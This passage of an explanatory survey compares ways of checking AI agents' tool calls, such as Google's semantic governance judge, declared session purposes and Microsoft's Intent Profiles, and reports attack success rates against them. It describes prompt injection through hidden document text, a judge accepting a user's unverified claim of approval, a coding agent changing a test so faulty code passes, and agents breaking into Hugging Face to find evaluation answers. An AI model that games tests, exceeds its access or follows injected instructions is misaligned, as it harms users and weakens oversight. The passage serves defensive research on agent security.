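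Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy into the agent's prompt without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini, this reduced the attack success rate on DTAP-150 from 22 to 17 percent, while the full system reduced it to 4 percent. The prompt did not reduce completion of harmless tasks, but enforcement reduced it from 86 to 75 percent. In 11 of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against two GPT models despite AIRGuard, the cause was that AIRGuard had not classified the decisive step as risky.

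### Rules that break with no attacker

Researchers have shown that attackers can split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same thing can happen by accident, when several components each follow their own rules but together break a rule of the organization.

In their simplest example, a purchasing agent may spend up to 100 dollars on a purchase without approval and up to 250 dollars a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars. Each is within the limit for a single purchase, but the day's total is 270. Kurady and colleagues distinguish four kinds of violation, and the other three examples come from business insurance:

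| Kind | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Three purchases of 90 dollars exceed a daily limit of 250 | Add a check on the total |
| Threshold laundering | A customer with 210,000 dollars of past losses passes a limit of 250,000, and a later document adds 75,000 | Repeat the check just before the final decision |
| Authority creep | Several components remove warnings from a file until too few remain to send it to a manager | Count the warnings again from the original evidence |
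| Context collapse | A series of summaries drops four of five important facts before a person reviews the file | Make the decision again from the original documents |

The authority creep example begins with four warnings, and the policy sends any file with three or more to a manager. One component finds that two addresses belong to the same property, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. One warning remains, so no manager reviews the file. Any one of these changes alone would have left three warnings, enough for a review, so no single component caused the outcome.

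But the example is weaker than it looks. If the two addresses were in fact the same and the loss was a duplicate, the file had only two genuine warnings, and skipping the manager was correct. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error isn't authority creep. Authority creep requires components to settle questions on which reasonable people could disagree, and in the example only the floor area is clearly such a question.

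In context collapse, repeated summarizing removes facts that a decision depends on. For example, a summary reports a loss of 180,000 dollars but omits that the loss is "under investigation". The number is accurate, but an insurer would treat the two descriptions differently. Each component compares its summary only with the previous one, so none can measure how far the file has drifted from the original. The person at the end reads the file carefully but reaches the wrong decision because the important facts are no longer in it.

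Kurady and colleagues conclude that single-step checks can't detect these violations, however accurate the checks are. He and Yu's proof about missing state rests on the same reason, that a check can't use a fact it doesn't have. But not every case needs an elaborate new system. AWS's Dogwood can already add up amounts within a session, which would catch the three purchases if they happened in one session. Kurady and colleagues concede that moving a check to the end solves threshold laundering when only one quantity matters. All their examples are invented, and their paper has no data on how often such violations occur.

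The detector it proposes would keep the complete history and recalculate every important quantity from the original records. For context collapse, this means making the whole decision again, which takes almost as much work as doing the task without automation. If a component deletes a warning instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recover it. Taint labels wouldn't help with any of the four kinds, because none involves untrusted content.

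### Where the record ends

A rule over a sequence depends on a record of the whole sequence. Suppose the bookkeeping agent reads the payroll file on Monday and saves a summary in its notes. On Tuesday, it opens the notes in a new session and emails a supplier. If `payroll_read` starts as false in every session, the payroll rule allows the email. The check could attach a label to the notes instead, but it would have to keep that label for as long as the notes exist. AGATE can keep track of sources from earlier sessions, but it stores a limited number of fingerprints and discards the oldest.

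Work that passes between agents causes the same problem. If one agent reads the payroll file and asks a second agent to write to the supplier, the second agent's path contains no payroll read. The shared record Σ can supply the missing information, but Kyvvu's version updates with a short delay, so it may miss a violation when several agents act at once. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that an agent inherit at least the highest sensitivity level reached by any helper it used. They leave open how much else it should inherit.

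Organizations usually have no shared record. The framework of Kaptein and colleagues covers a single organization, and a firm that receives only the logs of another company's agent can discover a violation but can't prevent it. Even inside one firm, a daily spending limit fails if the purchases go through accounts that nobody has linked to the same buyer. FORGE can similarly miss events on a single computer, because a program that opens its own network connection can bypass the points where FORGE records them.

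A complete record can instead lead the rules to block harmless work. FORGE can't observe which parts of its context a model used, so it assumes that each output depends on everything the model had received. After the model reads one untrusted invoice, FORGE treats every later action in the session as tainted. After it reads one payroll file, FORGE treats every later message as sensitive. If the rules forbid all such actions, most of the agent's work stops. When FORGE used labels for the whole context, the agent completed only a third of its harmless tasks.

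Somebody therefore has to decide when a label no longer matters. FORGE's provenance policy does this in advance by accepting known destinations, which works only for suppliers already on the list. A firm could also give payroll and supplier email to separate agents, but then neither could do a task that needs both. Or the owner could review the blocked email to the supplier and release it. This works for a message about a payment, but if the email says "Let's meet at three", the owner would have to guess why the agent chose that time.

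## Checks that bring purpose back: Google's semantic governance policies

Some checks are meant to settle such cases by comparing each action with a purpose. Google offers one called *semantic governance policies*, which was still in preview in November 2026. A model judge compares every tool call with the user's request and with rules the company has written in plain language, and blocks any call that fails either comparison. Other designs compare actions with a purpose declared before the agent started, or with a description of the agent's job.

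### How Google's check works

When an agent's model answers with a tool call, the call passes through a gateway before it reaches the agent. According to Google Cloud, the gateway looks up the rules for that agent and sends them to a policy engine, along with the proposed call and the chat history. A language model there either allows or denies the call, and has no option to refer it to a person. If it denies the call, the agent receives a denial message instead.

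The comparison with the user's request is on by default and needs no written rules. If the user asked only for a calendar summary, the judge should deny an attempt to send an email. The company's rules can add limits, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. A rule can apply to all of an agent's tools or to one, and it can refer to a parameter by name.

The judge reads these rules as written each time. Nobody translates them into a policy language such as Cedar, so a compliance officer can change a rule without changing any code. But the wording then affects the verdict, so Google Cloud advises companies to state exact limits, such as 72 hours for a rented server, because a model does worse with vague words like "reasonable" or "expensive". It also asks for clear tool descriptions, since the judge uses them to determine what a call will do. A description that misleads the agent can also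 mislead the judge.

In one of Google's examples, the judge accepts a user's word as evidence of approval. A rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The judge blocks a 50,000-dollar campaign because nobody has mentioned an approval, then allows it when the user writes that a named vice president has approved the budget. A user who had never asked the vice president could write the same sentence, and AGATE wouldn't count it as an approval.

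### Three calls by a finance agent

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's main example, an agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com until the company publishes them, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The agent proposes three calls:

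| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the company's controller | Allow | The call fits the request and the rule |
| Email an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | Deny | The rule forbids it |
| Delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder, because of hidden text in a planning document | Deny | The user didn't ask for a deletion |

A fixed rule could easily compare the investor's address with `@example.com`. But it couldn't easily recognize unreleased results in the text of an email, so it might have to block all outside email until the release. A judge can read the email and let the agent write to the investor about a meeting. A fixed rule wouldn't need the clause about urgency and seniority, though, because no argument could change its verdict.

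Whether the deletion is legitimate depends entirely on the user's request. The same call would have been legitimate if the user had asked the agent to clear out the Forecasts folder.

### Verdicts that can vary

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns in the same article that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them, and recommends reviewing them in dry run mode first. In this mode, the judge logs its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. The documentation gives no error rates, so operators have to estimate them from these logs. A dry run on ordinary work can reveal legitimate calls that the judge would have stopped, but it reveals much less about missed attacks because ordinary work contains few attacks.

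The judge decides using only the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. Sehrawat therefore advises companies to put facts such as the date of the earnings release in the agent's instructions. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the date, the judge may allow emails too early. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes, so the operator has to turn streaming off.

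A judge model can also miss violations when it has many rules to apply. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had judge models apply a rule alone and then as part of a larger set. When the two verdicts differed, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set, and the verdicts differed more often as the set grew. In one case, a chatbot had recommended melatonin for a ten-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it had the whole rulebook. Asking judges to reason in a fixed structure didn't reliably help, but training the judge and clarifying the rules did.

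Liao and colleagues tested judgments of chatbot answers, not tool calls or Google's judge. Their results still give a company reason to retest its existing rules when it adds a new one.

A judge is also unnecessary where a rule contains only a number. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a sample customer service agent from Google that faces a customer demanding a 10,000-dollar refund on a 149-dollar order. The design assumes the customer may fool the model, so a gateway enforces the transaction limit with fixed rules. A gateway could enforce the 75-dollar refund limit in the same way.

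### A purpose declared before the agent starts

Google's judge has to interpret what a request covers each time the agent proposes a call. A product from the data security company Bedrock Data goes further by inferring the business purpose behind a user's task and evaluating the agent's behaviour against it, as Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) reports. If somebody writes the purpose down beforehand in a fixed format, ordinary code can make the comparison instead.

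Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes such a format. Whoever starts a session declares its purpose in a signed record, which the agent can't change. For the March invoice, the record could contain:

```
objective:   Pay the March invoice and confirm the payment
resources:   invoices/march/*, bank/payments, mail/suppliers/*
actions:     read, pay, send
off limits:  payroll/*
```

The check compares the action type and target of each call with these lists. An entry under "off limits" overrides every other permission. The declaration can only narrow what the agent may already do.

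This comparison is one of six conditions, all of which a call must meet. The others require the following:

- The agent has a verified identity.
- The call is within the agent's permissions and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination of actions.
- The call belongs to the current task.
- A high-impact action has a single-use approval for its exact parameters.
- The audit log is available.

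A forbidden combination could be reading confidential files and emailing outsiders in the same session, which is close to the payroll rule.

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo with a method that removes the model's own resistance. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call. Across 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the success rates were:

| Attack | Without the checks | With the checks | Condition mainly responsible |
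|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75 to 100 percent, depending on the domain | 0 | Forbidden combinations |
| Deleting something | 38.6 percent | 4.0 percent | Declared purpose |
| Manipulating records such as calendars | 90.5 percent | 12.1 percent | Declared purpose |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the user's task, so the declaration allowed both. If a task requires creating one calendar event, for example, a declaration that permits writing to the calendar also permits the attacker's event. The other four were deletions, which succeeded because nobody had forbidden combining reading and deleting.

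The design also relies on other software to check parameters. On InjecAgent, another set of attacks, the design stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4 percent of the 510 attacks that do harm with a single call.

The checks also reduced the amount of legitimate work completed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed despite an attack fell by 13.9 percentage points overall, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who granted approvals. In banking, it fell from 68.8 percent to 50.0 percent, or to 58.8 percent with simulated approvals. Muruaga also compared the design with hand-written Progent rules. No attack succeeded against either system in the domains available for both, and Progent's average task completion was 1.6 points higher. On this evidence, declaring a purpose did no better than writing rules over parameters.

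### A profile of the agent's job

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a purpose for the agent as a whole instead of for one session. They build an *Intent Profile* from three sources, which take precedence in this order when they conflict: the organization's policies, the responsibilities of the agent's role, and the developer's configuration. The profile sets out the agent's mission, the tasks it may do, the tools and data it may use for them, and what it must refuse.

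The user's request isn't one of the sources. Google's judge and auto mode's judge both treat the request as a trusted standard for the agent's actions, but Copty and colleagues check the request itself, because a user may be mistaken or try to misuse the agent. If an employee asks the bookkeeping agent to research holiday flights, searching for flights matches the request but not the profile.

They define an agent's run τ as faithful to its profile P if every step is:

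`Preserve(τ, P) ⇔ C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 for every step t`

Here aₜ is what the agent does at step t and hₜ is the context. C is 1 if the behaviour fits the profile and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that refuses a malicious request is still faithful. Copty and colleagues don't assume that anyone can compute C perfectly, so their detectors only approximate it.

One detector sorts requests into four classes before the agent acts. A request with an explicit attack objective is *malicious*. Any other request is *benign* if it fits the profile. If it doesn't fit, it is *abusive* when the user is deliberately trying to repurpose the agent and *out-of-scope* otherwise. Telling abusive requests from out-of-scope ones requires guessing the user's motive, but a policy check that only has to allow or deny can refuse both without guessing.

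Copty and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests into the four classes (average F1) | 45 percent | 79 percent |
| Recognizing out-of-scope requests (F1) | 8 percent | 76 percent |
| Detecting unfaithful runs on AgentDojo (AUROC) | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| Protecting the agent by cleaning up its input | 78 percent | 85 percent |

F1 combines the share of a detector's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. In the AgentDojo row, the detector without a profile had the agent's raw configuration instead. In the last row, the alternative was DataFilter, an existing program that removes planted instructions.

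The improvement on the first two tests is large, but the benchmark suits the method. The researchers assigned each label using their own definitions before a language model wrote the request, and a second model rejected 102 of the 1,000 samples for not matching their specifications. The rejected samples may include ambiguous requests, which are the hardest for a real check.

The AgentDojo result is more independent because its labels came from what happened in the simulated environment across more than 10,000 runs. The improvement on AgentDojo was smaller. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that audits an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of a hijacked goal, scored 0.909. The profile-based detector also examines a run only after it has finished, so it could report a wrongful payment but couldn't stop it.

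### Reading the agent's stated reasons

A purpose that comes from the user or the company still doesn't show why the agent chose an action. Forrester, an analyst firm that sells research on the subject, wants security teams to evaluate agents' reasoning along with their goals, tool calls and outcomes.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that looking for misbehaviour in the chain of thought can be "far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone". This is plausible because an action may look ordinary when the plan behind it isn't. For instance, if a coding agent changes a test so that faulty code passes, the change can look like a routine correction even though the chain of thought describes the shortcut. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, add that the chain of thought may help reveal a model's goals and values.

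OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but warns that this may not last. It uses such monitoring alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. The chain of thought also leaves out some of the model's computation, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that an action is harmless.

OpenAI's finding need not conflict with Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from auto mode's judge, because OpenAI is looking for signs of misbehaviour, while the judge decides whether to permit an action. An operator could combine the two by letting the agent's reasoning make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. For example, the monitor can stop a routine-looking upload if the agent writes that it will use the upload to get around a restriction, but it should ignore a claim that the owner has surely approved the upload.

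An agent could then use a misleading explanation to hide a problem, but not to gain a permission. The operator loses this protection if they relax other checks because the monitor has found no problems.

### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders of intent checks argue that the same call can be legitimate in one case and not in another. Copty and colleagues note that an authorized tool call can still serve an unintended purpose, and Forrester criticizes traditional controls for detecting actions but missing their purpose. Google's Forecasts example supports this argument, because only the user's request shows whether the call is a clean-up or sabotage.

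Forrester's main example supports its case less well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to an evaluation. Forrester says the agents meant to satisfy the objective OpenAI had assigned, not to hack a company. A check that approved the objective could have let the attack proceed, while a rule against contacting outside servers would have blocked it regardless of the objective. Forrester avoids this problem by defining intent to include the agent's constraints and the actions it selects, but that makes an intent check largely a check on actions.

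Defenders of action checks object that nobody can guarantee or audit a judge's guess about purpose. Google's warning that verdicts can vary confirms that they are right about the guarantee. Their objection about auditing is weaker, because Google logs every verdict with a written reason, which a reviewer can use to find bad decisions. But the judge, unlike a fixed rule, may give a different verdict when it is run again, and the written reason may not be what determined the first verdict.

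Muruaga's declared purpose is a compromise between the two positions. Code can apply it consistently. However, the proofs in *Bounded Agents* cover permissions and forbidden combinations, and they don't establish that the declaration includes the right things.

### Paying a new supplier

Suppose a printing company sends the bookkeeping firm its first invoice, for 620 dollars, payable to account 7315-0048. The agent proposes that payment in three different situations. Nobody has run this test, but the designs suggest these verdicts:

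| Situation | Fixed list of supplier accounts | Google's judge, with no rule about new suppliers | Declared session purpose | Intent Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asked the agent to pay the invoice, and it is genuine | Deny | Allow | Allow, if the declaration covers payments to any account | Allow |
| The owner asked the agent to pay the invoice, but a fraudster has changed the account number | Deny | Allow | Allow, on the same condition | Allow |
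| The owner asked only for a summary of the invoice | Deny | Deny | Deny, if the declaration covers only reading | Unclear, because paying suppliers is part of the agent's job |

Defenders of intent checks are right about the genuine invoice and the summary. The call is the same in both cases, and the owner's request shows which payment is legitimate. The fixed list blocks the unwanted payment only by blocking the legitimate one too.

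Knowing the purpose doesn't help detect the altered invoice. The firm owner's request, the session's declaration and the agent's job are the same as for the genuine invoice, and an honest agent would give the same reasons for paying. The only difference is who holds account 7315-0048. Asking the firm's owner to approve the payment helps only if the owner checks the account number against something other than the invoice, for example by phoning the printer on a number from its website.

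If the number is correct, the owner can include it in the request. FORGE's rule, which accepts account numbers from the user's request, would then allow the payment without consulting a judge. The owner could also add the account to the supplier list, so a fixed rule can handle the printer's later invoices. A judge would still be useful for stopping unrequested payments to listed suppliers, as long as its approval couldn't override a refusal by the fixed rule.
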